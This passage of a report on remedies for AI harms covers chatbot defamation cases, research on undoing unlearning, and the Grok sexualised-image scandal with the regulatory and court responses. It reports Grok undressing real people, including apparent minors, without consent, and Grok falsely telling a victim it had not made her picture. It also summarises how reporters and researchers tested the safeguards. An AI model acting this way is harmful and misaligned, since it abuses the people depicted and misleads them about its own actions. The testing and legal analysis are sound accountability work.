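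The models were small and old compared with those behind today's chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT, but the risk probably does, because operators keep training their models after release. OpenAI would have to test Holmen's correction, and everyone else's, after every update. An edit also targets one specific mistake, so it may not help if the model starts accusing Holmen of fraud instead of murder.

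Unlearning has similar problems. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in 2026, cites tests in which further training recovered more than 88 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Outsiders cannot do this to ChatGPT because they cannot change its weights. But the paper also cites evidence that ordinary training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning, so OpenAI could undo it by accident.

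Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can also bring back removed information. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, also from 2026, tested a new removal method after heavy compression. The model's score for knowledge it should have forgotten rose from about 19 to 29 on a set of news articles but fell from about 31 to 25 on a set of books. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a 2025 comparison of methods, found that compression undid the removal of particular content more than the removal of dangerous technical knowledge. This is a problem for individuals, whose requests usually concern particular content.

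Rewording a question can also make unlearning much less effective, as *TULIP* (2026) found when testing two existing methods. The paper's new method remained effective under rewording and moderate compression but weakened under heavy compression. The techniques are improving, but a regulator who ordered OpenAI to make a model unlearn something would still need to test many wordings and repeat the tests after each update.

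All of these methods also need a list of what to remove. If the accusation against Holmen did not come from any document, OpenAI has nothing to put on that list.

### Defamation suits against chatbot companies

A defamation suit can bring compensation and publicity, but normally only if someone other than the claimant saw the false statement. Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, so a suit might have failed on that requirement. The GDPR has no such requirement, which made a data-protection complaint the better choice for him.

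Brian Hood was one of the first people to threaten to sue over a chatbot's false statements. ChatGPT had said he was guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In March 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error. An Australian court would have required him to show serious harm to his reputation, but not that OpenAI was at fault. He dropped his plan to sue after a newer version of ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim. He received no compensation, but his lawyers' letter may have been enough to get the false statement blocked.

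The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the Georgia case about the radio host, also pointed to ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which under Georgia law ruled out punitive damages. A correction request is therefore worth making even if the operator is likely to ignore it. It also puts the company on notice, so the claimant has better evidence of fault if the chatbot then repeats the accusation.

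Other cases have ended without a ruling on whether a chatbot defamed someone:

- Jeffery Battle, a businessman in Maryland, sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. In October 2024 the court sent the case to private arbitration under Microsoft's user terms.
- Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

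As Battle's case shows, people who use the chatbot that harmed them may lose the right to go to court by accepting its terms. Few claimants could put as much pressure on Meta as Starbuck, who had a large online following.

German courts can act faster. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a German campaign group, received public money. German law allows such orders against false statements of fact without proof of fault or financial loss. They suit a claimant who mainly wants a chatbot to stop making a false statement, but getting one still takes a lawyer and a court willing to act against a foreign company. American courts also refuse to recognise some foreign defamation judgments.

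### Filing a correction request without a data-protection law

The shopkeeper in Myanmar whom a chatbot falsely accused of planning an attack has fewer options than Holmen. Myanmar has no independent data-protection authority, so he would probably start with the chatbot company's own form.

OpenAI's form is largely a result of action by the Italian authority, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and lifted the ban on condition that OpenAI gave people ways to request correction and erasure, among other changes. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. The court that annulled Italy's later fine did not undo these changes, and people outside Europe can use some of them.

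To use the form, the shopkeeper would first need a record of the false answer, including the exact question, the date, the language and a screenshot. He should ask the question several times, in Burmese and English, because the answer may vary. He would also need to know which company to contact. If he saw the accusation in an app built on another company's model, he should write to both companies.

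Under the policies the main companies published in 2025, he could then try the following:

- OpenAI accepted correction requests through its privacy portal. It warned that it might not be able to correct every error for technical reasons, in which case people could ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output.
- Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised a reasonable effort to correct false personal information, with a similar warning.
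- Google took requests to correct personal data in answers from its chatbot, Gemini, but described this as a right under certain privacy laws.
- Meta had a form for personal information in its AI's answers. It asked for evidence of the answer and considered requests under local law.

Because of the references to local law, a company that treats correction as a legal right can tell someone in Myanmar that he does not have that right. Even if the company agrees to help, no authority will check the result, and he has nowhere to appeal if it refuses or never replies.

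Blocking a name could also cause more harm in Myanmar than in Norway. Most people in Myanmar have no family name, and many share the same personal name, so blocking the shopkeeper's name could affect thousands of others. He should ask the company to block the accusation rather than his name.

If the chatbot took the accusation from a web page, he should also ask the site to correct the page. A search engine can remove a page from its results by changing an index, which is much simpler than changing a model. But Staufer notes that Google requires proof of identity for removals under Europe's right to be forgotten, and a person who has fled a conflict may have no documents.

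He could also try complaining in Ireland, because the GDPR can also protect people who live outside Europe. OpenAI would probably object that its Irish company is responsible only for users in Europe and that its American company serves everyone else. noyb's argument that the American company really controls the model would then weaken his case.

A shopkeeper in Kenya would be in a stronger position because Kenya's Data Protection Act includes a right to correction. He could complain to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, though the office would still have to persuade a company abroad to comply.

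A case in India may help settle whether local courts can hear claims like these. ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, mainly over copyright. It also complained that ChatGPT had attributed invented news to it, including an interview with the politician Rahul Gandhi that never took place. Reuters reported in January 2025 that OpenAI disputed the court's jurisdiction because the company had no office in India and kept its training data on servers elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI announced it would open an office in New Delhi.

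## Reporting an image to the platform: Grok's sexualised pictures

A picture on a social network is easier to remedy than a chatbot's false statement, because the platform can find and delete the picture. The person in it can tell the platform where it is without needing a lawyer or a regulator, and the platform decides whether to take it down. This process is known as notice and removal.

Reporting pictures to a platform for removal works best when harmful pictures appear one at a time. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, was posting about 190 sexualised pictures a minute on X, according to an estimate in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

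### How Grok published altered photographs

Someone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate used to have to upload her photograph to a special tool, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how Grok turned this into a single step. After xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, he could reply to a photograph she had posted on X, mention Grok's account and describe the change he wanted. Grok's account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where her followers could see it.

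In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all of them under another person's post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Some teenage girls had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and men then asked Grok to sexualise the same girls, which it did.

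Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. On 6 January X's head of product said engagement on the network had reached a record, but did not mention the pictures.

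### How many pictures were sexualised

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, got their total from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

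The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 per cent, which implies about three million in total. These included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

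The two estimates differ partly because the CCDH also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had agreed, so the number of victims may be lower than the number of pictures. But both estimates leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Most of the people shown were probably not famous. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6 per cent of a separate collection of 20,000 Grok images.

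### What happened when people reported a picture

X told journalists that it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with local authorities, according to TechSpot. But when Bouchaud checked on 2 January, most of the content was still online. On 15 January, the CCDH found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X. Engadget adds that some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts containing them.

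These checks do not show how many people had reported the pictures. A 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, cited by Fontana and colleagues, tested X's response to reports. X removed none of the images the researchers reported through its form for non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those they reported for breach of copyright.

The law helps explain the difference. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and under American copyright law a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from being sued. A woman who took the original photograph normally owns the copyright and can try sending a notice. If a friend took it, the friend would usually have to send the notice.

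Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act is aimed at nudity and explicit sexual acts, so it may not help someone whom Grok depicted in a bikini.

A report can also fail because the platform's staff see nothing wrong. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, the group reported a post during its work on non-consensual sexualisation, and X replied that the post did not violate its policies. Some people can take such a refusal to an outside appeal body. It is unclear how X's response varies by language. English dominated the posts Bouchaud collected, but people also wrote to Grok in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese, so victims needed reviewers who could understand the request as well as the picture.

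Even a fast removal doesn't delete copies that people have already saved. The woman suing xAI over a bikini picture says it stayed up for three days, which is long enough for strangers to save it. Platforms can block uploads that match the digital fingerprint of a removed picture, but a new picture made from the same photograph may have a different fingerprint.

### Why deleting a picture does not change the generator

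Arve Hjalmar Holmen wanted OpenAI to correct what its model produced about him. A similar correction would do little for a woman whom Grok has undressed in a picture, because the user supplies her photograph and the model needs no information about her in its training data. Even if xAI removed every picture of her from that data, the next user could still have Grok undress her.

A system fix has to stop the editing itself. The operator can limit who may use the feature, refuse certain instructions, check each result before publishing it, or disable the editing of real people's photographs.

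A filter that looks for words such as "naked" would miss many requests for sexualised pictures. Fontana and colleagues studied 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced such a picture on request. In 60 per cent, users asked for more revealing clothing, and in 42 per cent they asked Grok to remove clothes or expose more of the body. Other users asked Grok to change the person's pose or make a dress transparent, or attached a second picture of a costume for it to copy. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. The researchers therefore recommend checking the whole conversation along with the pictures.

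xAI had few people to do this work. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

### X's restrictions and the tests that followed

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation in public replies on the network to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that people could still generate pictures privately and for free in the separate Grok app. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that the website also allowed this, without a login, and would produce nudified images of minors.

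On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user. X also promised to block all Grok and X users from making such pictures in countries where this is illegal, but did not name them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

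The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test of the chatbot by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

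One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and would hate the picture, and Grok made it anyway. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. These refusals are good evidence that xAI could have built a stricter system.

The safeguards may also have protected some people better than others. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok still undressed him in the app, on the website and in its chat window on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

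The largest test of the public account came later, between 19 February and 27 March. Fontana and colleagues used ten research accounts to collect an approximately random sample of Grok's recent conversations. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3 per cent of the 50,041. X had refused the team's formal request for data.

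The 65 and 3 per cent figures cannot be compared to measure how far the restrictions reduced the share of sexualised images. The CCDH counted any image of someone in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. They also had no comparable data from before January. The surge in public images did subside, but Grok's account was still producing pictures that X had said it would prevent.

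Their data also show that just nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Since X had restricted image generation to subscribers, these were presumably paying customers whom it could identify and suspend. X had apparently not made good use of this easy measure.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the images were still on Grok's platform in June and that xAI removed the links after WIRED found them. In November, after Oregon and Virginia sued, the operator said it had acted promptly to tighten protections designed to refuse every request for explicit images of minors or real people, and it blamed users who worked to get around them (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). In January, Reuters reporters had obtained sexualised images without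 working around any protections, even though they told Grok that the subject objected.

### India's demand and the blocks in Southeast Asia

India's technology ministry wrote to X on 2 January, before X had restricted anything. According to Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026), the ministry told X to remove content, act against the accounts responsible, review Grok's technical design and governance, and report back within 72 hours. X's first reply described its takedown policies, and the ministry found the reply inadequate, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Describing how X deletes pictures could answer only part of the letter, because the ministry had also asked about Grok's design and governance.

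Government sources later told Storyboard18 that X had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and accepted its mistake. Nobody has published a breakdown of the blocked content, so a woman in India could not tell from the figure whether her picture was included.

Indonesia went further on 10 January by becoming the first country to block Grok. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an Indonesian official said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic pictures made from photographs of Indonesian residents. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day, after sending X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. The Philippines followed on 15 or 16 January (reports differ). RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, saw a regional shift in which Southeast Asian states were acting early on AI safety after years of adopting other countries' rules late.

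Singapore's regulator chose to talk to X without blocking Grok, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S’pore in talks with X*.

All three blocks ended within about three weeks, on different terms:

- The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would restore access. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported that xAI had pledged to disable features that could make deepfakes and to exclude pornography. Officials said they would keep monitoring the app.
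- Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after meeting X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X had confirmed the required security measures. The regulator did not specify them, Channels TV noted.
- Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after X sent a letter promising technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* says the ministry would check these measures continuously and could reimpose the block.

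Indonesia's terms were the strictest on paper, because the government said it would test X's measures itself. No test results appear to have been published. The Philippine pledge was the broadest, since disabling all such editing would fix the system itself, but it applied only to a version of Grok for the local market.

The blocks stopped people in those countries from using Grok, but did little for the people in the pictures. A user in another country could still alter an Indonesian woman's photograph. X itself remained available, and the pictures Grok's account had already posted there were not removed by the blocks. X's promise to block such editing where it is illegal has the same weakness. It depends on the user's location, so it does not protect a woman in Jakarta from a user in a country where the editing is legal.

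### Brazil's tests of the generator

Brazil kept Grok available and pressed X through three public bodies. The lawmaker Erika Hilton had complained to federal prosecutors and the data-protection authority by 6 January, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press' *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil’s Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* reports that X answered an early government inquiry by pointing to its existing policies, and that the Digital Rights Secretariat then concluded that those policies had failed and that the service had a "design defect".

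On 20 January the prosecutors, the data-protection authority and the consumer agency jointly recommended that X stop Grok from making such pictures. They also gave X up to 30 days to create a procedure for finding, reviewing and removing the pictures already on the platform, according to Agência Brasil (2026). The demand for a procedure was the most useful to victims of any these countries made, because a woman would not have to discover and report each picture if X searched for them itself.

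X said it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, but the Brazilian authorities then checked Grok and found that users could still make sexualised deepfakes. In February they gave X five days to prevent this or face legal action and fines, Firstpost reported.

In April the data-protection authority was still examining the safeguards. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* that most of the evidence X had submitted was its own declarations.

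None of these governments appears to have obtained money for the people in the pictures. Victims who wanted compensation had to sue, and some did.

### What made X act

There is little evidence that individual reports caused the January restrictions. People could report pictures throughout the surge, but X left image generation open to all users for about the first week. Complaints seem to have had more effect when they became public. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on X about a picture of herself, and The New York Times later quoted her post.

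X introduced the paywall two days before Indonesia's block, so it can't have been responding to a national block. It may have been responding to the letter India had already sent, to the international news coverage the story was already getting, or to the prospect of more investigations.

The timing of the 14 January restriction fits pressure from Indonesia and Malaysia better, since it came within days of their blocks. But other governments were also investigating, and X applied the new rule for Grok's account to users everywhere. If X had only wanted to regain access to those two countries, it could have changed Grok just there. The promises to the Philippines and Indonesia are easier to attribute to the blocks, because X or xAI made them directly to the governments that then restored access, though it is much less clear that Grok changed as a result.

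The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, after the paywall and the bikini rule were in place, so the investigation cannot be credited with either. It was still open on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

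## Collective actions over Grok in Amsterdam and California

Most people whom Grok undressed in images lost too little money to interest a lawyer. A collective action lets them share the cost of lawyers, experts and court fees. Berger Montague, an American law firm, filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in California on 23 January. The complaint relies partly on a state law that provides at least $750 for each person whose likeness a company wrongly uses to sell something. One minimum award would not pay for a lawsuit, but 10,000 would total $7.5 million.

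A month later Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court in Amsterdam without asking for compensation. It obtained an order 30 days after issuing its summons, while the California plaintiffs spent about eight months just keeping their case in California.

### Suing as a victim or as an organisation

In an American class action, one or more victims sue on behalf of everyone who fits a definition. A judge must first certify the class by deciding that the claims are similar enough to hear together. Members share any money the class wins, and those who have not opted out normally lose the right to sue separately.

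The claimant in Amsterdam was an organisation, Offlimits, rather than a victim. Since 1994, Dutch law has let a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its articles of association cover them. A 2020 law known as the WAMCA added collective claims for damages, with stricter conditions on how an organisation represents its group and finances the case. Judges can waive many of these conditions for public-interest cases. The judge did so in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), and did not require Offlimits to name any victims or show how many it represented.

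That is a considerable advantage for people who want to keep a picture secret. xAI asked the California judge to make the plaintiffs there reveal their names. He refused because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

Suing as an organisation also made the case easier to prove. Offlimits says in its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) that victims usually do not know which tool made the picture of them. An individual would have had to show that Grok made hers, whereas Offlimits only had to show that Grok could still make such pictures.

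### How Offlimits reached a foreign operator

Offlimits wrote to xAI and X on 4 February, demanding that they stop, and initially got no reply. On 19 February the court agreed to shorten the usual notice period and set a hearing for 12 March.

None of the three defendants was based in the Netherlands. xAI is in California, X Corp. is in Texas, and X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe, is in Dublin. On 24 February a bailiff left the papers for the American companies with the public prosecutor's office in Amsterdam, to be forwarded under the 1965 treaty on service abroad. He also sent copies by courier, registered post and email, and asked officials in California and Texas to deliver them. The Irish company's papers went through the European Union's system. All three companies sent lawyers to the hearing, so delivery did not hold up the case.

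Jurisdiction caused little delay either, partly because of the companies' documents. xAI's privacy policy names xAI as the controller of European users' personal data, and the GDPR lets people sue a controller in the country where they live. The judge treated Offlimits as the person whose data was at stake. This reading is awkward because the pictures do not show Offlimits, and an appeal court might question it. For some claims against the American companies, the judge relied instead on a Dutch rule that lets a court hear closely connected claims together.

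### The video of 9 March

On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make non-consensual intimate pictures of real people. They said strict safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January.

The two sides met on 9 March. Later that day Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok produced it without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits sent this and other examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing. The companies repeated the prompts in the version of Grok built into X and said it refused them.

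This did not satisfy the judge. The safeguards the companies described apparently did not cover the separate Grok app. The companies had also claimed that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, yet argued that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance.

Offlimits brought summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge gives a quick provisional ruling without a full trial, and reasonable doubt about the safeguards was enough. Its few examples raised that doubt, although they cannot show how often the safeguards fail and the companies had only a day to examine them. The companies could test Grok far more thoroughly than Offlimits could, but they failed to remove the doubt.

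The companies also argued that users make the pictures and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, whether or not it is also liable for them. Offlimits therefore did not have to argue about who is the author of a generated picture, though someone claiming damages might have to.

Offlimits had relied on *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that an online marketplace must check for consent before publishing sensitive personal data. The Amsterdam judge did not cite *Russmedia*. In *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, however, Jahangir (2026) sees the same logic in the Amsterdam ruling and points out that Grok generates the harmful content itself.

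### Whom the Dutch order protects

On 26 March the judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands with a function that wholly or partly undresses them without their explicit consent. The judge also prohibited xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X's two companies may not offer Grok on X while it breaks these prohibitions, although only the first prohibition applies to X Corp.

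Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. The payments would go to Offlimits, not to the people in the pictures, although The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* calls them damages. If all three companies reached the cap, they would together owe less than 0.2 per cent of the $20 billion that, according to the summons, xAI raised in January.

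Offlimits (2026) announced that the ruling "applies worldwide". It argued that because Grok does not check where victims live, xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere. Offlimits had described its case more narrowly in the summons, calling the undressing claims "exclusively intended to protect persons who have their habitual residence in the Netherlands". It had a legal reason to do so: a Dutch collective action needs a close link to the Netherlands, which the claimant can show if most of the people the action protects live there.

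The wording of the order produces different results depending on who is in the picture and where the user is:

| Person in the picture | User in the Netherlands | User in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Adult living in the Netherlands | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Adult living in Jakarta or Nairobi | Not covered | Not covered |
| Child living in Jakarta or Nairobi | Prohibited if the picture is child sexual abuse material under Dutch law | Not covered |

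Offlimits had asked for a ban that applied "in any event" to Dutch residents, which could have covered people elsewhere too, but the judge left out "in any event". The summary in the Amsterdam District Court's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026) also limits the ban to images of people living in the Netherlands and to images made or distributed there. The order therefore does not legally protect a woman living in Jakarta, and Offlimits could not claim a penalty if Grok were used to undress her in an image.

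Offlimits has a stronger practical argument, which is that X can block users by country, as it had promised in January, but it is much harder to tell where the person in a photograph lives. If a user in Brazil uploads a picture of a stranger from Utrecht and Grok digitally undresses her, xAI breaks the order. The surest way to comply is to stop Grok from undressing anyone without their consent.

But xAI could choose a less reliable option, such as blocking photographs posted by Dutch accounts, strengthening its filters for everyone while accepting some failures, or treating the capped penalty as a cost of business. The order does not specify which safeguards to use.

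Jahangir reported that the companies had ten working days after delivery of the judgment to confirm in writing how they had complied. No appeal, published confirmation or penalty claim appears to have been reported by early December. The companies may have complied and told only Offlimits. They had also said before the hearing that their safeguards applied worldwide, so even a global improvement since March would be hard to attribute to the ruling.

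### The proposed class in California

The California plaintiffs want money as well as changes to Grok. The first plaintiff is the woman from South Carolina who found a bikini version of her photograph on X. According to Berger Montague, X at first refused to remove it, and more than 100 people saw it. She also complained through Grok's chat window and received replies that Grok had not made the picture and could not generate images.

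Three other plaintiffs had joined her by the end of July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). Two are X users, including a man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph. The lawyers do not describe the fourth plaintiff as an X user. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor.

The class proposed in January would include everyone in the United States depicted without consent in a sexualised or revealing deepfake that Grok created and disseminated. The fourth plaintiff, whose pictures did not appear on X, might not fit this definition unless the lawyers changed it. The definition also excludes everyone outside the country, as the one in the Rohingya case did.

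The lawyers do not explain this limit. They argue that California law can apply to people in every state because xAI is headquartered there and runs Grok from there. A similar argument could help a woman in Nairobi. But including her would lead to disputes about foreign law and about whether a Kenyan court would recognize an American settlement, so class lawyers often leave out people abroad.

The claims in the complaint include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and misuse of people's likenesses. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle than it was for the Rohingya refugees, because Grok made the pictures and its own account posted them.

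The design claim is the most useful for a system fix. It compares xAI with its competitors, which the lawyers say:

- remove sexual and abusive pictures from the training data
- hire outside experts to try to defeat the safeguards before release
- block requests likely to produce a deepfake
- instruct the model not to make such pictures
- check each finished picture with a second AI model before showing it.

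The lawyers say that xAI failed to do these things properly. They quote instructions that xAI published, which told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions said otherwise. They also argue that Grok should be able to delete its own posts when the person depicted asks. A victim could then have had a post removed without waiting for X to answer her report.

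If the case reaches discovery, xAI may have to hand over internal tests that show how it chose its safeguards. Offlimits got its order much faster, but without seeing any such records.

### X's Texas clause and the request for a pause

xAI tried to move the case to Texas. Since November 2024, X's user agreement has contained a forum clause directing users to courts in the northern part of the state. That district does not include Bastrop, where X is based. Goldman, the law professor who defends Section 230, told KQED that the company was "judge shopping", meaning that it chose a district where it expected friendlier judges.

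The company argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" on two notices about changes to the terms and had kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not shown which screen each plaintiff saw. They added that the man from New Jersey joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future versions.

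xAI had reason to expect success, since three judges in the same California district had already enforced X's clause. In one of the decisions favouring X, a judge found that the people suing had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). In New York, a woman suing over nude pictures made with Grok failed to delay her own case's transfer to Texas, Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July.

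Victims who ignore the clause can be sued themselves. xAI sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Few victims could afford to defend a second lawsuit while pursuing their own.

Grok has separate terms, which also include a Texas forum clause. In August, a California judge refused to enforce that clause in a privacy case because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms noticeable enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. A forum clause can therefore fail because of a web page's layout, but a claimant needs a lawyer to make that argument.

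xAI also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the deepfake case during related criminal proceedings. He refused both to pause the case and to move it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, apparently in late September. It was still only a proposed class action then. The plaintiffs would have to win certification before they could obtain money for anyone else, and they have not yet proved their claims.

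### Who pays for a collective action

The judge in Amsterdam ordered the companies to pay Offlimits €2,226.57 in costs, including €1,177 for its lawyers. Dutch courts normally award lawyers' fees on a fixed scale, so Offlimits' actual legal fees were probably much higher. Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a Dutch fund for victims, supported the case.

Commercial litigation funders pay the costs of a lawsuit in exchange for a share of any money it wins. An order to stop doing something produces no money to share, so funders could not have made a normal return on Offlimits' action. Actions like it therefore depend on donors, public money or lawyers willing to work for low fees, even though they may be among the least expensive ways to seek a fix to an AI system.

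A claim for damages can attract investors or, in the United States, a law firm working for a contingency fee. Victims then receive less money, and a funder may prefer an early settlement to a long fight over safeguards. Dutch courts can check that an organisation claiming damages has enough money and remains in control of its case.

These arrangements are harder to copy in some low-resource jurisdictions. Kenya and India do not let lawyers charge fees that depend on winning, so a Kenyan organisation would probably need a charity's support, as the petitioners suing Meta in Nairobi did. South Africa allows success fees, within limits.

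### Victims in Jakarta and Nairobi

A woman in Jakarta or Nairobi will receive no money from either case. The Dutch order helps her only if xAI complies by changing Grok for everyone. An American settlement could also help her, but only if xAI agreed to better safeguards and applied them beyond the United States.

The evidence conflicts on whether xAI makes such changes worldwide. Its lawyers told Offlimits that the January safeguards applied globally by the 20th. On 23 January, Berger Montague wrote that the restrictions had limited such pictures in Britain but had done nothing to stop them in the United States. A victim abroad cannot find out which account is right for her country, and neither case gives her a right to demand an answer.

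If she waits for the California case, she could also run out of time to sue xAI herself. An American class action can stop the time limit from running for members of the proposed class, but she is not one of them.

If she had an X account, the terms would probably require her to sue in Texas, because users outside Europe contract with X Corp. Texas is about as far from Nairobi as California is, so losing a court that has shown some willingness to hear these claims would hurt her more than the distance. If she had never used X or Grok, this requirement would be hard to enforce against her.

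People can in principle join a European action. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue for groups of consumers, including across borders within the EU. People who live outside the country where the court sits must actively join any claim for compensation. Dutch damages actions generally have the same requirement.

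A Kenyan woman whose neighbour used Grok to digitally undress her would still need European law to protect her. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU mainly when it offers services to people in the EU or monitors them there, and neither condition covers her. A Dutch action for a group made up mostly of Kenyans would also need another link to the Netherlands, such as harmful conduct that took place there.

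Organisations can bring similar cases in some of the countries where the harmed people live. Under Kenyan law, the Katiba Institute and its partners won the order to delete Worldcoin's iris scans without naming everyone scanned. Indonesia also allows class actions, but a claimant there would again have to bring xAI before the court and enforce any order against it.

Brazil has let prosecutors and associations bring collective claims since 1985. In 2018 the consumer organisation Idec sued ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, over cameras that estimated passengers' emotions, age and sex. A court awarded 100,000 reais for collective harm in 2021, and an appeal court later raised this to 500,000. Idec was suing a company in the same city, so it did not need to serve court papers abroad.

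India's courts hear public-interest petitions, which people can bring without being victims themselves. In 2023 the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla used one to ask the Delhi High Court for rules on deepfakes. He brought it against the government, which could regulate many operators at once but could not itself undo a deepfake of a victim.

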